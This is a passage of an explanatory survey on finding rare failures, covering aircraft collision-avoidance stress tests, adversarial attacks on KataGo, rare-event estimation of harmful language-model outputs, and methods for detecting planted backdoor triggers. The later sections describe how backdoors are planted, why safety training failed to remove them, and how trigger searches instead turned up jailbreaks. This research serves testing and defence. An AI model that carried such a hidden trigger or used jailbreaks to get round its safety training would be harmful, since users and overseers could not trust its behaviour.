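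The possible seed sequences form a tree, in which each branch is a choice of the next seed. The team explored it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by Go programs. Each run works as follows:

1. Start at the root of the tree. If this point has had N visits and the search has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there, try a new random seed. After 100 visits, this allows about 25 seeds.
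2. Otherwise, choose the known seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
3. Repeat at the next point. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and keep the run if it has the best total so far.

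For each starting position with two aircraft, the team allowed 2,000 runs of up to 50 seconds each, or at most 28 hours of simulated flight.

### What the searches found in ACAS X

The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions were chosen to be dangerous and the search then picked the most awkward manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues ran plain random simulation on the same two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, and it found no near mid-air collisions.

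Few of the failures had a single cause. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb. During the pilot's five-second delay in responding, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot's second delay left too little time, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also been turning towards each other.

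The most important failure found involved three aircraft. Aircraft using ACAS X coordinate in pairs, sending messages that tell each other which way not to go. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they fly around it. In this case, all three received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way. The teams responsible for ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, already knew of this problem and were working on it. Finding it is at least good evidence that the search can find real faults.

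In some other failures, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. ACAS X could prevent more of these collisions by alerting pilots earlier, but it would then also alert many who were in no danger. Lee and colleagues judged the manoeuvres so unlikely that the designers had to weigh preventing these collisions against the extra alerts.

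The team also compared ACAS X with TCAS by running two simulators with the same seeds and rewarding the search when one system failed and the other didn't. Each comparison used 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each.

| Near mid-air collision with | But not with | Runs found | Starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes issued advisories for two aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed them, which brought the aircraft back together. The counts don't show how much safer ACAS X is. Ordinary simulation is better for that. In one set of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 17% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS.

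Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, and the results became part of the safety case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The developers needed flight tests as well as simulation. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Sydney Katz, Robert Moss and colleagues (2025) report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance problems. Nine months of trial operation across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed further changes. The stress tests had assumed perfect sensors, so they could not have found a fault that depended on sensor errors.

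### Why the search gives no guarantee

The search found no near mid-air collision for 82 of the two-aircraft starting positions, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Tree search approaches the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but this search used only 2,000. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can also settle on a local optimum, a failure that no small change makes more likely even though a very different failure is more likely.

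They also argue that knowing the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This is true only if the search has found the most likely one, and the limit applies to each path separately. A million different paths, each a thousandth as likely as the first, would together be a thousand times as likely. Estimating that combined probability requires different methods.

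### Opponents trained to find a weakness

Adaptive stress testing starts a new search for each encounter, whereas a trained adversary can learn patterns in a system's behavior over many runs and exploit them in later ones. Researchers have tried this on programs that play Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them.

The full Go board has 361 points and about 10^172 possible positions. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reviews earlier exhaustive solutions, which covered the 5 × 5 board and most rectangular boards of up to 30 points. Programs have still beaten the best human players on the full board for years, so Go is a good test of whether excellent average performance rules out simple failures.

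Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and this one exploited a different weakness.

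This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

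The adversary loses to amateurs, so a tester who looked for weaknesses by choosing ever stronger opponents would never have chosen it. Professionals and others had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. The trigger is also simple enough for a person to learn. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

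### Trying to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The repaired program soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was to build a new program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which recognises mainly local patterns. The table gives the results for newly trained adversaries:

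| Repair | Type of attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
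| The same version | Ring, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. According to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The separate adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but training that adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training the program it attacked.

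Each repair worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against variations. The variations look nearly the same to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned many separate examples instead of the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training to resist them, so more efficient searches would help. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the 2024 results suggest that this change alone won't remove the weakness.

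The results show that a system can perform far better than any human on average and still have a failure with a simple trigger, which years of normal use may not reveal. The win rates don't predict how often a network would fail in normal use, since ordinary opponents don't build these rings on purpose. Similarly, the weather and air traffic a controller encounters aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

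### A truck towed backwards

A search can vary only the events its simulator includes. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

The following February, Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles, having already updated the fleet. It said its cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup persistently faced a different direction from the tow.

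Waymo's cars had driven more than 7 million miles without a human driver, and its engineers had simulated billions more. However, a search that only varies the speeds and paths of ordinary vehicles will never produce a truck that travels backwards at an angle. Someone has to add such a truck to the simulator before a directed search can look for the distances, angles and speeds at which the car misjudges it.

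A rare trigger can also do more damage than its rarity suggests, as the second collision shows. Both cars ran the same software, so the same truck caused the same mistake twice, much as one flight plan stopped both of NATS's machines.

### AI systems that search conventional code

Language models now also help find faults in ordinary software. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free software library that many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. FFmpeg's developers have since fixed it.

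Fuzzers generate huge numbers of altered input files and check for crashes. They may run a line of code five million times and still miss the one unusual value that makes it fail. They often favour files that reach new parts of the code, so they may not keep trying different values on lines they have already reached. A language model can read the code, work out what the programmer assumed, and construct an input that breaks the assumption. It can then run the program to test that input.

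The report comes from the company that sells the model, but the flaw is easy to verify. Judging how many other flaws the model missed is much harder because, unlike a model checker, a language model doesn't keep a complete record of the states it has ruled out.

AI systems can also repair code, but an attacker may find a way around the repair, as happened with KataGo. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which one AI agent attacked a program and another tried to fix it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. Some repairs stopped the original attack but not a modified one. The agents continued from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent trials, and the result doesn't show that repairs generally succeed 2% of the time.

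### When a search finds nothing

The 3/n rule for random tests doesn't apply to a directed search, because each run depends on earlier ones and the search targets unusual conditions. Two thousand directed runs without a failure therefore don't show that the failure rate is below 3 in 2,000.

What an unsuccessful search shows depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that, before the search, an engineer thinks there is a probability q that a failure exists within the simulator's limits. If a failure exists, the search has a probability s of finding it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a failure exists is:

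q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

If q is 50% and s is 90%, this falls to 9%. If s is 20%, it falls only to 44%.

Engineers can estimate s by planting faults in the controller, or by running the search on an old version with known faults, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate is reliable only if the unknown faults are about as hard to find as the known ones. The closeness score ρ gives some further evidence. If the lowest ρ in thousands of runs is 0.01, the aircraft came within a few feet of a near mid-air collision, and the engineer should keep searching around that run. A lowest score of 2 is more reassuring, but if the controller switches abruptly between two pieces of advice, a tiny change in the encounter can turn a comfortable pass into a collision.

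## Can the probability of a failure nobody has seen be estimated?

To decide whether a system is safe enough to use, people need to know how often a failure will happen. A search that finds one shows only that it can happen. Two older statistical techniques can estimate the probability of a failure too rare to turn up in ordinary tests, and since 2024 researchers have adapted both to language models.

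### What plain sampling costs

The simplest estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. If n independent runs each fail with a small probability p, a tester can expect about np failures, and that count typically varies by about √(np). The relative error e is therefore about 1/√(np), which gives:

n ≈ 1/(p·e²)

Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures, however rare they are. That takes about 10 million runs if the probability is one in 100,000, and 100 billion if it is one in a billion. The 3/n rule needs far fewer runs, but it gives only an upper limit on the probability.

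### Changing the odds

Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation, then weights each one to correct for the change. Suppose a controller fails only when five independent conditions hold at once, and each holds in 10% of runs, so the probability of failure is 0.1^5, or 10^-5. A tester changes the simulator so that each condition holds in half of the runs, which makes one run in 32 fail. Each of these failures is (0.1/0.5)^5 = 0.00032 times as likely in reality as in the altered simulator, so the tester counts it as 0.00032 of a failure. The estimate is still 0.00032/32 = 10^-5, but collecting 100 failures takes only about 3,200 runs.

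If a run x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the altered simulator, the tester weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), counts every other run as zero, and averages over all the runs. This estimate of the failure probability is correct on average as long as the altered simulator can produce every failure that could happen in reality.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be very wrong in a single test. Suppose the controller has a second defect, which a different combination of events triggers with probability 4 × 10^-5, and the altered simulator makes that combination rarer, at one run in 10 million. A test of 3,200 runs will almost certainly miss the second defect and give an estimate of 10^-5, when the true total is 5 × 10^-5. If one run does hit it, that run has a weight of 400 and the estimate jumps to more than 12%. The average is correct only because these rare overestimates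 balance the usual underestimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A common check, the effective sample size, falls when a few heavily weighted runs dominate the result. But it is calculated only from the runs that happened. In the example, every observed failure has the same weight, so the check does not detect the problem.

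### Reaching the failure in stages

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the ρ that falsification tools minimise. For aircraft encounters it could work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and find the value of ρ that only the 100 most dangerous fall below, say 12.
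2. Make small random changes to those 100 until there are 1,000 encounters with ρ below 12. Find the value that only 100 of these fall below, say 5.
3. Continue until about a tenth of a group are near mid-air collisions. Suppose this happens in the fifth group.

The probability of a collision is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-5, estimated from 5,000 runs. The random changes must follow a rule that keeps common encounters common, so that each group is a fair sample of all encounters below its limit. If the groups were perfect samples, the error would be about 21%, and plain sampling would need 2.2 million runs to match it. In practice the error is larger because the encounters in a group resemble one another. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows 20,000 runs for each of the five levels, or 100,000 in total, where plain sampling would need 10 million.

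This method goes wrong when the score is misleading. For example, an abrupt switch in a controller's advice can make encounters that end in collision nearly identical to ones that pass at a comfortable distance. The procedure discards those passes in the first round, so it never gets near the collisions. If it then finds another, rarer kind of collision, its estimate covers only that kind. Repeating the procedure might not reveal the mistake, because every run can miss the same encounters.

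### Random inputs and random outputs

Many controllers always respond to the same input in the same way, so any randomness comes from the inputs. But a language model usually chooses each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 safe answers and then a harmful one.

A language model's "failure probability" can mean how often a randomly chosen prompt leads to a failure, or how often one particular prompt does. An overall rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails once in a million attempts. Developers can look for a prompt that always fails and block it, but they have no such prompt to find if every prompt fails occasionally.

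### The first estimates for language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied failures triggered by random inputs. They counted it as a "failure" when a transformer output a particular token chosen in advance. The transformers had one, two or four layers and always output their most likely next token, so only the input was random. The prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random tokens from Python code, with each token drawn independently.

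To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) prompts per recipe. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the squared errors in the paper.

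| Method | How it works | 1 layer | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single guess | Gives the same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | Fits a normal distribution to the target token's lead or deficit | 11 | 12 |
| Recombination | Splits the network's internal activity into two parts and pairs them in new ways | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | Makes each helpful input token more common, independently of the others | 4 | 7 |
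| Importance sampling, random walk | Changes one token at a time, so that it can find helpful combinations | 6 | 5 |

The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Recombination gets 4.3 billion pairs from 65,000 runs, but it treats the two parts of the activity as independent. With many more runs, recombination improved only up to a point and stayed worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption must have been wrong.

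These errors would probably be larger in real use. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a tester wouldn't normally know.

A developer tests a few hundred prompts, but users will send far more, and some of those will be riskier than any the developer tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

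The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the harmful answer with probability 10^-8, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10^-4. The exponent has halved, and if the pattern holds, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, giving 10^-2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^-1 for 100,000.

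Jones and colleagues tested Anthropic models from 2024 on model-written requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings for the worst prompt, some of which used only 100 test prompts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of judging whole answers.

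### Making a rare answer common

In 2026, several teams published methods for estimating the probability that a model fails on a fixed prompt. Most of these methods alter the model so that it fails more often, then use the results to estimate the original model's failure probability.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each request once can miss harmful answers. The team gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the team sampled 10,000 answers to each.

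They then used importance sampling, with an unsafe version of the model as the altered simulator. To make it, they recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, computed the average difference, and added some of it to the model's activity while it was writing. The results matched those of plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 10^-4.

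The team also reports much smaller probabilities, down to 5 × 10^-12 for one request to the model Phi-4, but nobody has checked them. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below 10^-4, and excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer.

Yang and colleagues estimated much lower probabilities. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original, then used the copy for importance sampling. Training requires a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, but no examples of the event itself. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9. They chose events whose probabilities they could also estimate reliably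 by a separate method, to provide reference values.

For events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 for events with probabilities below 10^-7. This margin is wide, but without such a method a tester would probably see no examples. The 800-fold reduction is for a simple kind of event, the appearance of a chosen token in the output. An event such as an agent deleting a database would be harder to turn into a training signal.

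In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model still fails after extra training meant to stop the failure. In their main example, Qwen3-8B must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the code's running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test.

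ALE compares the model's token probabilities before and after the extra training and reverses the change. Going back one step gives the original model, and further steps in the same direction make the failure more common. At 5.5 steps, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The team can use the token probabilities in those failed answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate is changing at that point, then extend the trend back to the trained model to estimate its failure rate.

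Suppose the failure rate falls by a factor of five with each step. The trained model's estimated rate is then 12%/5^5.5, or about 1.7 × 10^-5. If the true factor is four, the actual rate is about 6 × 10^-5, so a modest error in the slope makes the estimate more than three times too low. The trend may also bend between the measured point and the trained model. Even so, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

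Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same altered answers. It was more accurate than extending the trend for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. Whole functions could fail in several ways, and the altered model did not always reproduce them all. When it didn't, importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far off, as in the example of the controller with two defects. Extending the trend avoided these large errors.

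| Work | Models | Lowest probability checked | Saving over plain sampling | How the team knew the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | About 10^-9 | Over 800 times less computation for the rarest simple events | Separate estimates for specially chosen events |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | About 10^-5 | Up to about 1,000 labelled answers instead of hundreds of thousands | Independent direct sampling |
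| Angell and colleagues | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | About 10^-4 | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | 10,000 plain samples per request |

The savings aren't directly comparable, because one is measured in computation, another in labelled answers and the third in all answers. Savings also grow as events become rarer.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study unusual outputs without building an altered model. They start with a story written by a small model, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject each new version using a rule that gradually favours the unusual property they are studying, such as text that is hard to read. They repeat this with stronger and weaker preferences for that property and combine the results. Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known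 probabilities below about 10^-5 and found no examples. Their explanation is that small edits to a story rarely reach an event that has no near misses. This is plausible, although they were testing a competing method.

### Estimates over many prompts

For random inputs, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. The method makes small changes to the numbers inside the network instead of to the prompt, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the failure. It therefore avoids the zero estimates that importance sampling methods often return when they find no examples of the rarest events. However, it assumes a distribution for those internal numbers, and any mismatch with the real distribution biases the result.

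Wu and Hilton also found that the best method depends on how errors are scored. One of their scores penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low by about 6.7, and one that is ten times too high by only 1.4. Recombination can beat the new method under that score because recombination tends to overestimate. When both kinds of error counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too high may be better than one that is too low.

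SCARCE uses multilevel splitting when nobody knows how to write a score for how close a case is to failure. It learns the score from examples of failures and normal cases, by measuring how close a new case's internal representation is to those of the failures. In one test, a small fraction of a large hypothetical group of users tried to trick a language model. The test used the internal activity of the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

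Wang and colleagues also prove that, under an assumption about the sampling at each level, there is a limit on how far a SCARCE estimate can exceed the true probability. This guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are usually the more dangerous error in a safety assessment.

Most of these methods need access to a model's internals. RARETRAP, the tool introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's answers, so the team could test the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight ones. It uses multilevel splitting to estimate, with as few as 200 prompts, how often a model writes an extremely long answer and, for the open-weight models, how often it repeats itself. A mathematical procedure generates the prompts based on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed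 substantially when the team used a different model for this. The team describes the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### Estimating from the weights alone

A tester may be able to calculate a failure probability without running the network. Suppose a unit computes 3·x1 + 4·x2, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result is also normally distributed, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The chance that it exceeds 25, or five standard deviations, is about 3 in 10 million. Plain sampling would need over 300 million runs to get within 10% of that figure.

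Deeper layers are harder because the outputs of ReLUs don't follow a normal distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) approximates each layer's distribution from that of the layer before, keeping track of the distribution's shape as well as its mean and spread. For sufficiently wide MLPs (plain feedforward networks), this method reaches a given accuracy with much less computation than sampling, and it works particularly well for rare events.

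The networks in that comparison were untrained and had random weights. Random weights make it reasonable to assume that small effects combine in a typical way. Training can make that assumption wrong because it changes the weights so that some effects work together. The team also used the method to help train models, but that is far from estimating how often a large language model will fail.

Wu and Hilton illustrate why the approach is worth pursuing with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would fail. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the chosen output's probability as 2^-256 without finding an input that triggers it. This estimate would be badly wrong if someone had secretly added a rule that produced the chosen output whenever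 the input contained a certain word.

### Can an estimate cover an unanticipated trigger?

All these estimates depend on the choice of inputs and the definition of failure. One objection is that both will leave out a trigger nobody anticipated.

The objection is weaker when applied to defining failure, because a tester can define a failure by its result without knowing its cause. The definition "one flight plan stops both machines" would have covered the NATS shutdown without mentioning duplicate waypoints. For less clear-cut failures, Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to judge the output, for example to assess whether some code contains a bug. The judge will make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable model could behave harmfully in ways the judge doesn't detect.

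Even a good definition would not have been enough to estimate the probability of the NATS failure. Multilevel splitting requires a score for how close each flight plan came to stopping the machines. A natural score would count how many of the six necessary features a plan had, but someone could write that score only after finding the defect.

The choice of inputs is a more serious problem. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, their estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Someone with an accurate figure for the original wording would still know almost nothing about the risk from users who phrase the request differently. Similarly, an estimate based on ordinary Go games could have correctly put KataGo's chance of losing to a ring attack near zero, but would have been useless once an opponent learned the attack.

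Wu and Hilton reply that testers can use a distribution wide enough to include every input that might occur. If it gives each input at least 1/K of its real probability, the real failure rate is at most K times the estimated rate. For example, a tester who isn't sure how often a drone will meet strong gusts could simulate them more often than seems realistic. If K is 100 and the estimated failure rate is 10^-9, the real rate is at most 10^-7, even if the tester misjudged how often strong gusts occur.

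This is a good answer for a physical controller with a few inputs, provided the simulator can produce every relevant condition. Estimating the probability is much harder for a language model. If the tester draws all 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens with equal probability, a failure that only one prompt triggers has a probability of 10^-5,000. None of the language-model methods has been checked against a probability below about 10^-9. A narrower distribution of realistic text would make many triggers less rare, but someone would have to decide what counts as realistic, and an attacker who plants a trigger can choose one outside that distribution.

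## Can a hidden trigger in a language model be found?

An attacker who tampers with a language model's training data can plant a backdoor trigger, a word or phrase that makes the model behave differently. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that in experiments by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoor behaviour. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository therefore has a reason to look for a trigger.

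Planted triggers are also useful for testing search methods, because researchers can plant a trigger, run a search and count how often it misses. With accidental triggers, such as the rings of stones that defeat KataGo, nobody knows how many others a search has missed.

However, methods that find planted triggers may not find accidental ones. A planted trigger is usually a fixed phrase that appears in many training examples and always leads to the same behaviour, and a search can exploit all three properties. Nobody has tried to hide an accidental trigger, but it may be a relation between ordinary parts of an input, as in the NATS flight plan, and may not appear in the training data at all.

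### Checking every token

Some accidental triggers are single tokens, and a tester can check every token in a model's vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. If the two collections differ in content, the vocabulary may include tokens that rarely appear in the training text, such as the well-known "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such a token may cause the model to make things up or produce garbled text, and users may be able to exploit it to get round safety measures.

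Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe an automatic way to find them:

1. Set aside tokens that ordinary text never produces and those that encode only part of a character.
2. Rank the rest by how little training seems to have affected them. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, the embedding of a token that never appears in training stays near its small starting values or shrinks towards zero. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the method instead measures how similar each one is to those of known unused tokens.
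3. Take the most suspicious 2% and use prompts that would normally make the model repeat the token. If its probability stays below 1% in all of them, the token is confirmed as under-trained.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
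| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J has three times as many as GPT-2 XL although both use the same tokenizer, probably because GPT-J's training text differs more from the text used to build the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX has only 10, and its developers used the same dataset to build the vocabulary and train the model.

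Land and Bartolo ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible tokens of the model OLMo to see what the 2% cut-off misses. They confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which the shorter check had found. The full check tests for only one kind of fault, so it would miss a token that the model can repeat normally but that also switches it to some other behaviour.

The same approach fails for phrases because there are too many to test. At 1,000 tests a second, a tester could try every token in Llama 3's vocabulary in about two minutes. Every pair would take 190 days, every triple about 67,000 years, and every sequence of five tokens about 10^15 years. Ranking by embedding doesn't help either, because a phrase has no embedding of its own. "Current year: 2024" could be a trigger even though the model was trained on each of its tokens many times.

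### Reconstructing a trigger

Instead of trying every phrase, a search can look for a short one that shifts the model's outputs in the same way across many prompts. This is called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. A typical method adds a few arbitrary tokens to a batch of prompts and calculates a score that is lower the closer the outputs are to the suspected behaviour. It then estimates how the score would change if it replaced token t with token w:

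change in score ≈ (e_w − e_t) · g

Here e_w and e_t are the two tokens' embeddings, and g is the gradient, the slope of the score for each number in the embedding. After calculating g once, the search can quickly rank every single-token replacement. It tests the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. For a five-token phrase and Llama 3's vocabulary, each round ranks about 641,000 replacements instead of 3.5 × 10^25 phrases. But the formula assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two tokens, so the estimates can be wrong and the search can get stuck.

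Reconstruction works well when the trigger has a strong and uniform effect. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors designed to survive further training by a user. These attacks make the model represent every text that contains the trigger in nearly the same way. In a backdoored version of the language model BERT, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between different texts' representations from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. In a clean version, it rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. *Patronus* reports detecting at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 models.

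Triggers have proved harder to find in models that write free text. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The searcher can see the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger. Three gradient-based methods never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests without the trigger.

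Jailbreaks are false positives in a search for the planted trigger, but they are also real faults. The methods found jailbreaks because they optimised for the harmful behaviour, which inputs other than the planted trigger could also produce. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating an unusually large number of working jailbreaks as a warning sign, even if nobody finds the trigger.

They also ran a simpler test, adding the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts, then ranking the trigger and tokens by how often the behaviour followed. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked. But the team had included it among the candidates and knew where in the prompt it belonged, so the test doesn't show that someone who didn't know the trigger could find it.

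### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Microsoft researchers found a way to produce such a list without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. Many of the outputs closely match training examples, often including the trigger.
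2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Add each to a few ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a working trigger: the prompt's other tokens give it little attention, the model becomes more certain of its next tokens, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

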